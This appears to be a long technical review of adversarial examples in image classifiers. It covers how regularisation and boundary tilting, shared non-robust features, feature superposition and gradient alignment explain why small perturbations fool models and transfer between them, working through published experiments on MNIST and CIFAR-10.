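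The constant b′ cancels out of the formula, so shifting the boundary without rotating it doesn't change the mean distance. A very strong penalty can therefore give the boundary a good direction but a poor position. Carmichael and Marron illustrate this with two clouds of 20 points each. When they add a single point to one cloud, an SVM with a small C assigns every point to the larger class. Tanay and Griffin blame the same cancellation for the very high error rates of their most heavily penalised SVMs.

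### Threes against sevens

In 2016 Tanay and Griffin trained seven SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, raising C tenfold each time from 0.00001 to 10. The tilting angle was 0.048 of a right angle (about 4 degrees) at the smallest C, where the penalty is strongest, and 0.92 (about 83 degrees) at the largest. The cosines of these angles are 0.997 and 0.125, so the formula gives a roughly eightfold fall in the mean distance.

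Test error was lowest in between, at C = 0.01. With C at 0.1 or more, training error approached zero while test error rose, the usual sign of overfitting.

The angle grew almost linearly with the logarithm of C, by about 13 degrees for each tenfold increase. The distance fell slowly at first and then faster, because a cosine changes slowly near zero and quickly near a right angle. If the growth was exactly linear, the angle at C = 0.01 was about 44 degrees and the mean distance was still 73% of its value under the strongest penalty. Nearly all of the eightfold fall then came after that point, where weakening the penalty also made the classifier less accurate. Strengthening the penalty a thousandfold, from C = 10 to C = 0.01, makes the classifier more accurate and almost six times harder to fool. Strengthening it further increases the distance a little more but reduces accuracy.

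The 2018 article extends the sweep to every pair of digits, with 81 penalty strengths per pair and 3,000 training images per class. Training error was lowest with weak penalties, mean distance was greatest with strong ones, and test error was again lowest in between. The boundary's tilt under a weak penalty depended on how hard the two digits were to separate. Tanay and Griffin suggest comparing a hard pair, 7s and 9s, with an easy one, 0s and 1s.

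### Tilting along directions in which the data hardly vary

A boundary can tilt by 83 degrees and still classify well because images don't vary equally in all directions. For instance, the corner pixels of a digit image are nearly always black. A classifier can put a large weight on one of these pixels without changing its answers on ordinary images, but the weight brings the boundary closer to those images.

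A training set with one noisy image shows how this happens. Suppose images have two pixels, which can take any value. The ordinary images are all (−1, 0) in class I and (1, 0) in class J, and the noisy image is (−1, 0.2) with the label J. The weights w = (1, 0) with b = 0 classify all the ordinary images correctly, each at a distance of 1 from the boundary, but misclassify the noisy one.

A hard-margin SVM, which must classify every training image correctly, ends up with w = (1, 10) and b = 0 instead. The ordinary images still score −1 and 1, and the odd image now scores −1 + 2 = 1. But ‖w‖ has risen from 1 to about 10.05, so fitting one mislabelled or unusual image has reduced the distance from the ordinary images to the boundary from 1 to about 0.1. An attacker can now fool the classifier by slightly changing the second pixel of an ordinary image.

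A soft-margin SVM, which allows training errors, makes this trade gradually as C increases. With enough ordinary images to keep the first weight at 1, its solution is w = (1, C/5) for C up to 50. The ordinary images are 0.98 from the boundary at C = 1, 0.45 at C = 10, and 0.1 at C = 50. The SVM classifies the odd image correctly only when C exceeds 25.

Tanay and Griffin also calculated how little the answers can change when the boundary tilts. If the data have no variance along some direction, tilting towards it multiplies every score by the same positive factor and changes no answers. If the data follow a normal distribution with variance 1 in the original direction and 0.000001 in the new one, tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the answer for only 0.2% of images. The same tilt reduces the mean distance to the boundary by a factor of about six.

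They tested the mechanism on artificial images of 100 by 100 pixels. The left half of each image was random noise, and the right half was all black in one class and all white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images per class learned to ignore the left half and weigh the right half evenly. Moving an image to this classifier's boundary turns the right half grey, and moving it further turns it into a real member of the other class. The changed images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because a person would change their answer too.

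Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the images in each class with pure noise, keeping the labels. No classifier can do better than guess on those images, so the lowest possible error on new data is 2.5%. The soft-margin SVM had a training error of 2.2% and a tilting angle of 0.032 of a right angle. The hard-margin SVM had zero training error, but its tilting angle was 0.97 of a right angle.

The design of the images puts the class means about 67 apart. The formula gives a mean distance of about 34 for the soft-margin SVM and 1.6 for the hard-margin one. Spread over 10,000 pixels, 1.6 is an RMS distortion of 0.016, which is barely visible. So a linear classifier that has memorised enough noise can have the almost invisible, noise-like adversarial examples usually associated with deep networks.

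This hard-margin SVM could memorise the noise because it had as many pixels as training images. When the number of pixels is at least the number of images minus one, there is generally a direction along which all images of the same class get exactly the same score. Statisticians call this data piling. It also occurs in the two-pixel example above, where every J image scores 1 and every I image scores −1. Carmichael and Marron show that a hard-margin SVM in high dimensions is closely related to the classifier that piles the data in this way. Such a classifier keeps the image closest to the boundary as far from it as possible, which leaves the average image closer to the boundary than it could be.

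On the real digits, Tanay and Griffin found that for C between 0.0001 and 0.01, the weight vector tilted mostly towards directions in which the digits vary a lot. From C = 0.1 upwards, low-variance directions became increasingly important and the weights began to look like random noise. The weight vector never tilted towards directions with no variance, because that could not improve the fit to any training image.

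### The price of accuracy and plain overfitting

Some tilting is useful. The nearest centroid classifier has the smallest tilting angle but usually not the lowest error, and a more accurate classifier may need a larger angle. Tanay and Griffin therefore divide adversarial examples into three types, according to the classifier they fool:

| Type | Tilting angle of the classifier | Why the examples exist | C in the 3-versus-7 sweep |
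|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | zero | even the nearest centroid classifier has them | 0.00001 (angle almost zero) |
| 1 | up to that of the most accurate linear classifier | the price of higher accuracy | 0.0001 to 0.01 |
| 2 | larger than that | overfitting | 0.1 to 10 |

If several classifiers tie for the highest accuracy, the one with the smallest angle sets the limit. Type 2 examples are avoidable, because some other linear classifier is at least as accurate and harder to fool.

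Among the three softmax models in the 2013 results, test error rose with every increase in λ. Even the least penalised model had almost the same error on training and test images, so none of them shows much overfitting. The larger distortions at higher λ probably required a loss of accuracy, as in the strongly penalised part of the SVM sweep, and they don't show that a penalty can make a good classifier more robust without making it less accurate.

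Tanay and Griffin suggested that the adversarial examples of deep networks are of type 2, caused by a non-linear version of boundary tilting. Their main evidence was that the perturbations are similarly faint, high-frequency and meaningless to a person. This evidence is fairly weak because other causes could also produce perturbations that look like noise. If the suggestion is right, better regularisation should make deep networks more accurate and harder to fool.

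### Scaling the loss and shifting the data

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, which Tanay wrote with Angus Galloway and Graham Taylor, provides the most direct test on an attacked classifier. It revisits an experiment by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, in which a logistic regression model separated 3s from 7s with a test error of 1.6%. When the attacker changed each pixel by up to 0.25, a quarter of its range, the error rose to 99%.

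Galloway and colleagues set the starting weights to the average 3 minus the average 7, which is the nearest centroid direction, and then trained with an L2 penalty. The trained model's error was 59% under the same attack and 4% on clean images. The starting weights had already lowered the error under attack to about 60%, with a clean error of 5.2%, so nearly all of the gain in robustness came from the direction of the boundary, as the tilting formula would suggest. A model trained from random weights with a much larger penalty got a similar result, with an error of 64% under attack and about 4% on clean images.

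An error of 59% is still bad, but a change of 0.25 per pixel is large enough to make some of the attacked digits ambiguous to people too.

Adversarial training, the more common defence, also changes which training images affect the boundary, but in a different way. For a linear classifier, the worst perturbation of length ε moves each training image that far towards the wrong side. Its loss becomes

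f(‖w‖ × (y d(x) − ε))

Weight decay changes the multiplier ‖w‖, which Galloway and colleagues describe as scaling the loss. Adversarial training subtracts ε from every distance, which they describe as shifting the data. A small shift makes images near the boundary count as errors, and training then moves the boundary away from them. A shift larger than most of the distances puts nearly all the data on the wrong side of the boundary, and training becomes unstable. In their experiments, training on perturbations of 0.5 per pixel failed altogether. Weight decay that is too strong, by contrast, only makes the model underfit.

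They concluded that weight decay is the sounder method, but their results are mixed. The adversarially trained model had an error of 29% against the attack it had trained on, half the penalised model's error. However, a different attack reduced the adversarially trained model's accuracy to chance by setting about 20 well-chosen pixels. The penalised model was reasonably robust to both attacks.

### The penalty as protection against a shared disturbance

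There is also a theorem that connects the SVM penalty to robustness, and it is older than the 2013 experiment. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, imagine an adversary who may move the training images, as long as the lengths of all the moves add up to no more than c. If no linear boundary separates the training data perfectly, the highest total hinge loss the adversary can cause is

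c‖w‖ + the hinge loss on the original images

Moving one image by a length t lowers its score by at most ‖w‖t, so moves of total length c can't raise the total loss by more than c‖w‖. Every boundary misclassifies at least one image, and the hinge loss of a misclassified image rises by the full ‖w‖t when it moves further in the wrong direction. The adversary can therefore reach the maximum by moving only that image, by the full length c. This makes minimising the worst-case loss the same as training an ordinary SVM with a penalty of c‖w‖. Standard SVMs penalise ‖w‖² instead, but a suitable choice of C gives the same solution.

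Tanay and Griffin cite this result to support their view. A larger penalty corresponds exactly to a larger allowed disturbance, but c limits the total disturbance across all the training images. With 10,000 images, an adversary who treats them equally can move each by only c/10,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that any particular image, let alone a new one, can withstand a perturbation of length c.

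If every image has its own budget ε, the hinge loss for one image becomes max(1 − y s(x) + ε‖w‖, 0), where s(x) is its score. The penalty on ‖w‖ is now inside the loss, as in adversarial training, and disappears for images far enough on the correct side of the boundary. Weight decay therefore protects against a disturbance shared across the training set, while adversarial training protects against one applied to each image.

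The theorem also covers other norms. Measuring a disturbance by its largest pixel change, the L∞ norm, corresponds to penalising the sum of the absolute weights, the L1 norm. This fits the logistic regression experiments, where the attack that changed every pixel by 0.25 produced an error of 43% with an L1 penalty and 64% with an L2 penalty of the same nominal strength.

### Evidence from neural networks

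A network of rectified units is linear in a small region around each image. There, its score equals the length of the score's gradient times the distance to a flat approximation of the boundary, so the gradient plays the same role as w. Weight decay shrinks these gradients, and images already classified correctly keep contributing to the loss. In a network with four such layers and no bias terms or batch normalisation, halving all the weights divides the scores by 16.

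To see whether this helps in practice, Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST, once with a weight decay of 0.0001 and once with 0.1. The test error was 1.6% with the low setting and 1.2% with the high one. They rescaled both networks' scores so that the median confidence on the test set was 0.95, because the network with larger weights might otherwise have reached high confidence sooner merely because its scores were larger. They then took one random image of each digit and perturbed it until the network was highly confident in a chosen wrong answer. The network with the higher weight decay needed larger perturbations, and these looked more like parts of digits.

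In the LeNet result, accuracy and robustness improved together, as one would expect if the weakly penalised network had type 2 examples. But the result comes from two networks and ten images, and the perturbations were not minimal. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier tried an L1 penalty on another kind of network for classifying digits and found no useful coefficient. A coefficient of 0.0025 left training error above 5%, and smaller ones had no regularising benefit.

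Galloway and colleagues also used a harder dataset, CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes. They trained two copies of a four-layer convolutional network, one with a weight decay of 0.001 and one without. Under fixed-budget attacks that changed each pixel by less than 16 of its 255 steps, the network with weight decay was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. The network without it did better under larger budgets, but accuracy there was only about 15%, not far above guessing. According to the paper, both networks also trained on adversarial examples after the first 50 passes through the data. If so, the gain comes from adding weight decay to adversarial training, and weight decay alone may have a different effect.

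Later theory suggests another way weak regularisation could bring a network's boundary close to the data, even without noisy images. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study networks whose training data lie in a flat subspace of the input space. Gradient descent never changes the part of the first-layer weights perpendicular to that subspace, because the gradient has no component in those directions. That part keeps its random starting values, so the network remains sensitive to changes that never occur in the data.

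The two-pixel example works the same way without the odd image. The second pixel is then always 0, so training without weight decay doesn't change its weight. If that weight starts at 3 and the first weight ends at 1, the images are 0.32 from the boundary instead of 1. Weight decay would gradually shrink the unused weight, and starting it at a smaller value would also help. Melamed and colleagues prove that both work in their setting. This is a reason to expect weight decay to help even when a network isn't overfitting.

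Real data only roughly meet the assumption. In MNIST, 153 of the 784 directions account for 95% of the variance, so the digits lie close to a flat subspace but not in it. The guarantee that small fooling perturbations exist also requires far more unused directions than hidden units. With 784 pixels, it covers networks with at most three hidden units. The weaker result, that the network has large gradients in unused directions, has no such restriction.

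Measurements on larger networks support the claim that the boundary is close to the data, but not the claim that weak regularisation brings it there. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched around each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images for up to 50 mutually perpendicular directions in which the boundary was near. The distance grew slowly from one direction to the next, and the boundary mostly stayed close in the directions between them. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Szegedy and colleagues that adversarial examples sit in isolated pockets, and is consistent with a boundary that runs alongside the data.

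Adversarial training moved the boundary away from the data, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the test accuracy. If overfitting were the main cause of close boundaries, one might expect networks that generalise better to have clearly more distant boundaries. However, Paiton and colleagues compared only two main architectures and leave the connection with overfitting to future work.

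Tanay and Griffin were themselves cautious about deep networks. In 2016 they found that the penalty stopped protecting even a linear SVM if the inputs were first rescaled to even out their variances. Two years later they wrote that, in their experience, weight decay helped less as models became more non-linear. They thought this limitation might be superficial, and perhaps fixable by better controlling the scale of the scores during training. But they also raised the possibility that this kind of regularisation cannot work on highly non-linear networks, because it relies on a linear approximation around each image.

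## The view that models share weaknesses because they learn the same features

One explanation for transfer is that models trained for the same task learn the same patterns from the data, so an attack that alters those patterns works on all of them. Overfitting explains transfer less well. If two models had each memorised the noise in their own training images, they should make different mistakes, and a perturbation that exploits one model's mistakes should rarely work on the other. Yet when the 2013 networks were trained on different halves of MNIST, perturbations made for one often caused errors in the other if they were large enough.

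If this view is right, a weight penalty has only a limited effect on transfer. For a perturbation of fixed length, transfer between two linear classifiers depends on the angle between their weight vectors and on the image's distance from the target's boundary. If models trained on the same data have similar weights whatever their penalty, the angle is always small. The penalty then changes the distance, and therefore how long a perturbation must be, but the same perturbation direction still works against both models.

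### Many small changes in the same direction

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave an early version of this account. Their argument starts with a linear score w·x and an attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε. The attacker does best by moving every pixel by the full ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. With n pixels and weights of average size m, the score changes by

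ε × m × n

The limit on each pixel stays the same as the image grows, but the total change in the score grows with n. For example, with 784 pixels, weights that are all 0.05 in size, and ε = 0.1, the attack changes the score by 3.92. Changing every pixel by the same amount but with random signs typically changes the score by only about 0.14, because most of the effects cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are nearly linear because designers favour nearly linear components, which are easy to train. To test this, they changed each pixel by ε in a single step, according to the sign of the input gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a softmax classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, whose units output the largest of several linear functions.

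In a nearly linear model, any perturbation with a positive component along the loss gradient can cause an error if it is long enough, so adversarial examples fill broad regions. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit along the attack direction, the network misclassified it over a wide range of distances. A second model with similar weights would probably be wrong in much of the same region. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that networks trained by the usual methods all resemble the linear classifier for the same task, and that this classifier learns about the same weights from any large subset of the data.

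Models that learn the same features should also agree on the wrong answer. Goodfellow and colleagues built adversarial examples on a deep maxout network and gave them to two shallow models, a softmax classifier and a radial basis function (RBF) network. The RBF network scores each class by how close the input is to a stored centre, so it is far from linear. When the softmax classifier and the maxout network both made a mistake, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for the RBF network and the maxout network.

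If the wrong answers were spread evenly, two networks would agree by chance one time in nine, but the answers may not have been spread evenly. In the same paper, 45.3% of a maxout network's confident answers to random noise were 5 and none were 8. A few common wrong answers could account for much of the RBF network's agreement. The 30-point gap between the two shallow models is better evidence that the models share something roughly linear.

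"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also describes an ensemble that averaged the answers of twelve maxout networks, which differed only in their random seeds. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% on attacks designed against the whole group and 87.9% on attacks designed against a single member. The weakness exploited in one network was evidently present in most of the others.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" provides weaker evidence on penalties. It reports an unsuccessful search for a useful L1 penalty on the first layer of a maxout network. The paper attributes this failure to the penalty overestimating what an attacker can do. The penalty treats each class's score as if the attacker could change it independently, although one perturbation can rarely align with every class's weights, and it doesn't fade when the model is already confident and correct. However,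 the search was for a penalty that lowered test error, and the paper doesn't report how the penalty changed the minimum perturbation. The penalty was also L1, whereas the 2013 experiment used L2.

### The objection from image size

Tanay and Griffin pointed out that the score grows with the number of pixels, as the attack's effect does. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, doubling the number of pixels doubles the score the attack has to overcome. The ratio between the attack's effect and the original score does not change.

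They tested this by enlarging the 3s and 7s in MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, interpolating between the original pixels and adding a little noise to both versions. A linear SVM had an error of 2.7% at either size. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool it on 99% of the test digits rose from 4.6 to 31, but the RMS distortion went from 0.164 to 0.155, so the attack was about as visible on the large images as on the small ones, despite the 51-fold increase in pixels.

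This is a good objection to the claim that high dimension alone makes a linear model vulnerable. But enlarging a digit adds no new information, whereas a larger photograph may contain many extra patterns that each weakly predict the label. A classifier that adds them all up could be easier to fool.

The objection also leaves open whether models learn similar weights. Tanay and Griffin's penalty sweep is more of a problem for that claim. Their most and least penalised SVMs have tilting angles of about 4 and 83 degrees respectively, so the two weight vectors are at least 79 degrees apart, with a cosine of at most 0.19. Training on the same digits does not guarantee similar weights when the penalties are very different.

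### Counting the directions two models share

Tramèr and colleagues measured how much two models share by counting mutually perpendicular directions in which an attack works. The number of such directions for one model is limited because the squared cosines between the gradient and a set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1. If k directions each have a cosine of at least α with the gradient, then kα² ≤ 1, so k can't exceed 1/α². Tramèr and colleagues proved that this limit, rounded down, can be reached if there are enough pixels, and they built their attacks accordingly.

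A perturbation of length ε crosses a flat boundary at distance d if the cosine of its angle with the shortest route to the boundary is at least d/ε. The largest number of mutually perpendicular directions that work is therefore (ε/d)², rounded down. With ε = 5, there are 25 when d = 1 and 6 when d = 2.

For two fully connected MNIST networks and ε = 5, an average of 44.28 directions fooled the source, and 24.87 of them also fooled the target. Random perturbations of the same length within the space spanned by these directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so the directions belong to one continuous region. Two convolutional networks shared much less, with only 2.24 of the source's 15.18 directions transferring to the target.

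The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions depends heavily on the perturbation budget. That budget was an L2 norm of 5, about three times the average distance of 1.64 that the same study measured from an image to a similar network's boundary. By the formula, doubling that distance would leave about a quarter as many directions. A penalty that moved the boundary farther from the images would therefore shrink the shared space at a fixed budget, even if the two models' gradients were as similar as before.

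Tramèr and colleagues found that two models' boundaries were also close together in directions other than that of an attack. They measured the gap towards the nearest test image of another class and towards a random input that the model put in another class. For most pairs of models, the gap in every direction, including the attack's, was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary. The gaps were much larger for attacks built on the SVM, and they attribute this exception to how their SVM handled ten classes.

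Adversarially training the target increased the average gap in the attack direction only from 0.32 to 0.63, so an attack of length 5 could still easily reach the target's boundary. But this was an early form of adversarial training, and Paiton and colleagues later found that adversarial training moves the boundary well away from the data.

### An attack that uses no model

The most direct evidence that shared weaknesses come from the data is an attack built without any model. Tramèr and colleagues took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, scaled it to an L2 norm of 4, and used it to move every test digit towards the other class. The digits remained readable, though some showed faint traces of the other digit.

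| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four models lost accuracy, although the convolutional network lost much less than the others. Tramèr and colleagues also proved that the shift must make a model misclassify some inputs if the model's internal features preserve the shift's direction well enough. The linear, quadratic and fully connected models met that condition, but the convolutional network did not.

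A very strong penalty turns a linear classifier's weights towards this same line between the class means. Attacks built on such a classifier are therefore close to the attack that uses no model, which may partly explain why they fool so many other models.

Two accurate models can both be vulnerable without sharing any attack. Tramèr and colleagues showed this by modifying images of 3s and 7s. They gave two central pixels opposite signs in each 3 and the same sign in each 7, so the sign of the pixels' product identifies the digit. A quadratic model can use that product, but a linear model has to rely on the digit's shape. Before the change, attacks transferred between the linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, small perturbations still fooled each model, but those that fooled one did not fool the other.

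So transfer depends on whether the models have learned the same patterns, and sharing a task doesn't guarantee that they have.

### Useful patterns that break easily

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) made this idea precise in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if y f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker changes every input, within the permitted limit, to make y f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

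Consider a feature f that measures an input's position along one direction, where the data have standard deviation σ. Scaling f to variance 1 makes it change by 1/σ per unit of distance, so an attack of length ε lowers the average of y f(x) by ε/σ. If the average starts at 0.5 and the attack has length 0.5, the feature is robust when σ = 2, because the average falls only to 0.25, but when σ = 0.1 the average falls to −4.5.

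Non-robust features of this kind therefore lie in directions where the data vary little. Tanay and Griffin argue that a weakly regularised classifier uses these directions to fit noise, but Ilyas and colleagues claim that these directions can also contain information that holds for new images.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard deep image classifier, on CIFAR-10. They altered each training image, by at most 0.5 in L2 norm, to make the network assign it to another class, and relabelled the image with that class. For example, they might invisibly alter a picture of a dog and label it "cat". They then trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels. They repeated this with photographs of animals from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes.

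| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | ImageNet animals test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class in the list and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The new networks must have learned something from the perturbations that also helps with unmodified images. They could not have done so if the perturbations exploited only the first network's mistakes.

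The result with random labels has another possible explanation. The visible content of the images no longer predicts the label, so even a slight change in a robust feature could create a new correlation for the second network to learn. Using the next class in the list instead of a random one rules this out. Every dog then has the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible content would learn to give dogs that label and would get ordinary dogs wrong. The 43.7% accuracy with these labels is therefore more convincing than the higher accuracy with random labels.

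Ilyas and colleagues also changed how robust a network was by changing only its training images. To replace each image, they started from an unrelated one and altered it until an adversarially trained network's last hidden layer responded to it as it did to the original. The new image kept mainly the features that the robust network uses. As a control, they made a second set in the same way with an ordinary network. They then trained a new network on each set with the same settings, including a weight decay of 0.0005. Accuracy on clean images was similar, at 85.4% for the network trained on the "robust" images and 87.7% for the control. Under attacks with an L2 norm of 0.25, accuracy was 48.2% for the first network and 0.8% for the control. Weight decay can't explain this difference because it was the same for both.

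If the theory is right, an architecture that learns well from the ResNet-50's perturbations should also tend to learn the same non-robust features from ordinary data, and so should be easy to fool with attacks built on the ResNet-50. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images. The architectures that reached higher test accuracy were also the ones that the ResNet-50's attacks fooled more often after normal training. Five architectures are not many, though, and both measurements may partly reflect how similar each one is to a ResNet-50.

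### What a penalty does to a non-robust feature

A small example shows how the penalty fits into this theory. Suppose each input has a label y, which is 1 or −1, and consists of two numbers that are independent and normally distributed within each class. The first has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The second number predicts the label better because its mean is two standard deviations from zero, compared with one for the first, but an attacker can reverse the sign of that mean with a change of little more than 0.1.

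A linear classifier that minimises the average squared error plus α‖w‖² has weights proportional to

( 1/(1 + α), 0.1/(0.0025 + α) )

| α | Ratio of the weights | Accuracy | Distance from an average input to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 40 | 99% | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 : 0.2 | 85% | 1.0 |

The penalty makes the classifier eight times harder to fool at an average input, but only because it discards most of a useful feature. The short distance at α = 0 is not due to overfitting, since the classifier would learn these same weights from unlimited data. The 2013 softmax models, which also lost accuracy as λ grew, may be similar.

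Two unpenalised classifiers trained on separate large samples would have almost identical weights and share nearly all their adversarial examples. The weights of the penalised and unpenalised classifiers have a cosine of only 0.22, and adversarial examples transfer between them in one direction. The smallest perturbation against the penalised classifier moves an average input 0.22 towards the unpenalised classifier's boundary, which is only 0.125 away. The smallest perturbation against the unpenalised classifier moves the input only 0.03 towards the penalised classifier's boundary, which is 1.0 away. Shared features are therefore compatible with the one-way transfer in the 2013 table, but the penalty here changes the direction of the weights as well as the distance to the boundary.

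Ilyas and colleagues proved a similar result for adversarial training when both classes follow normal distributions. The trained model behaves as if the data had extra variance in every direction, which makes it rely less on directions where the real variance is small.

### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) objected that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. He attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Each step of the attack had to push this network towards a chosen wrong class while keeping ten other ResNet-18s on the right answer. This should remove from the perturbation whatever the networks have in common and leave only what is specific to the target.

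The attack still fooled its target 99.3% of the time with an L2 budget of 2.5, but it made a newly trained ResNet-18 choose the same wrong class only 1.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for an ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment. A network trained on ordinary perturbations reached 33.2% accuracy on normal test images, while one trained on the new perturbations reached 2.8%, well below chance, because it had learned to give each class the label of the next one.

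Nakkiran's second example has no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 in every pixel, on a scale where black and white are 2 apart. But when he trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on nearly every test image. Stopping training after one pass through the data gave a robust network. Overfitting causes the vulnerability here, as it does for Tanay and Griffin's hard-margin SVM, and regularisation would be a sensible remedy.

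In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that adversarial examples can come from such bugs and said they had never meant to exclude them. Their claim was that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because non-robust features would remain. They also argued that Nakkiran's attack strengthens the link between features and transfer, since a new network learns nothing useful from the perturbations that don't transfer. When they added his result to their comparison of architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

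That reply is convincing about transfer, but the exchange does not settle what limits the minimum perturbation. Nakkiran's L2 budget was five times the one Ilyas and colleagues used for their relabelled CIFAR-10 images. His result shows that perturbations specific to one network exist within that budget, but not that they are the shortest. If the shortest perturbations exploit bugs, a penalty could lengthen them without changing what models share.

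*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a model should be able to learn good representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes adversarial examples that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots specific to one set of weights.

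### Features that interfere with one another

Neither side of that exchange explains how a network's internal workings turn a small change into a wrong answer. A more recent proposal is that the cause is superposition, where a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then can't all be perpendicular, so activating one also changes the apparent strength of others.

Suppose a network stores evidence for three classes in two dimensions, using the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The evidence for the classes is 0.6, 0.5 and 0. The network weights each direction by its class's evidence and stores the sum, (0.6, 0.5). It scores each class by the dot product of this sum with the class's direction, so class 1 wins with 0.6 against 0.5 for class 2. If an attacker raises the evidence for class 3 to 0.2, the stored sum becomes (0.4, 0.5) and class 2 wins, even though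 class 1 still has the most evidence.

A second network might use (0, −1) for class 3 instead. The same attack gives (0.6, 0.3), and the network still predicts class 1. This network has its own weaknesses, because extra evidence for class 3 now counts against class 2. Both networks represent the same three features, but they arrange them differently, so the attack doesn't transfer.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) found that small artificial networks with more superposition were generally easier to fool, and that adversarial training reduced their superposition. Their evidence from a ResNet-18 was only indirect, because nobody has a way to adjust superposition in a realistic network and see whether its robustness changes.

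Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested what this means for transfer. In their artificial task, the network receives evidence for several classes and must pick the class with the most, so the right answer is known even after an attack. When there were as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each attack size produced no adversarial examples. They then trained networks to represent seven classes in two dimensions, using different random seeds and three kinds of data.

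When the inputs were independent, the networks arranged the classes differently and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When the inputs were correlated in pairs, the transfer rate was 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks reached nearly the same arrangement and the rate was 98%. The networks in each group had learned the same task from the same kind of data, so transfer required both shared features and correlations in the data that forced those features into similar positions.

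These transfer rates come from the artificial task. Stevinson and colleagues showed that image classifiers trained from different seeds develop similar patterns of interference between classes. They describe superposition as a sufficient but not necessary cause of adversarial examples, which is a more modest claim than Gorton and Lewis's suggestion that it may be the primary cause.

Their results also suggest that weight decay could make deep networks more vulnerable in one respect. They trained vision transformers, another type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the networks' internal representations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between the attacks' effects on the classes and those predicted from interference rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This correlation indicates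 what kind of weakness the attacks exploit, not how large a perturbation has to be, so a strongly penalised network could still be harder to fool overall.

If strong weight decay squeezes features together in this way, it might make networks' weaknesses more alike. When Stevinson and colleagues directly limited the number of dimensions on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the interference patterns of networks trained from different seeds was 0.99 when they allowed two dimensions and 0.80 when they allowed ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation stayed at about 0.9 however many dimensions they allowed.

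## The view that smoother models produce attacks that transfer better

Demontis and colleagues found that how well an attack transfers depends heavily on the model it was built on, which should matter little if the attack works by altering features that all models learn. They recommend strongly regularised source models. They argue that a stronger penalty gives a smoother loss, which changes more steadily with the input and varies less from one training set to another. Perturbations built on such a model should then depend less on the particular images it was trained on.

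Their experiments also compare attacks from strongly and weakly penalised source networks on the same targets at the same perturbation budget, which the 2013 transfer table does not do.

### The first-order transfer formula

Demontis and colleagues define transfer as the target model's loss on the perturbed input. Let g_S and g_T be the input gradients of the source and target models' losses at an image x. A small perturbation r raises the target's loss by about r·g_T.

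The attacker can only compute g_S. If the source's loss is linear near x, the perturbation of length ε that raises it the most is

r = ε g_S / ‖g_S‖

The same perturbation raises the target's loss by about

r·g_T = ε × R × ‖g_T‖, where R = g_S·g_T / (‖g_S‖ ‖g_T‖)

R is the gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. For example, if g_S = (3, 4), g_T = (2, 0) and ε = 0.5, the perturbation is (0.3, 0.4), which raises the target's loss by 0.6. With R = 0.6 and ‖g_T‖ = 2, the formula also gives 0.5 × 0.6 × 2 = 0.6.

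An attacker who could compute the target's own gradient would have R = 1 and raise the loss by 1 in this example. R is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that remains after transfer.

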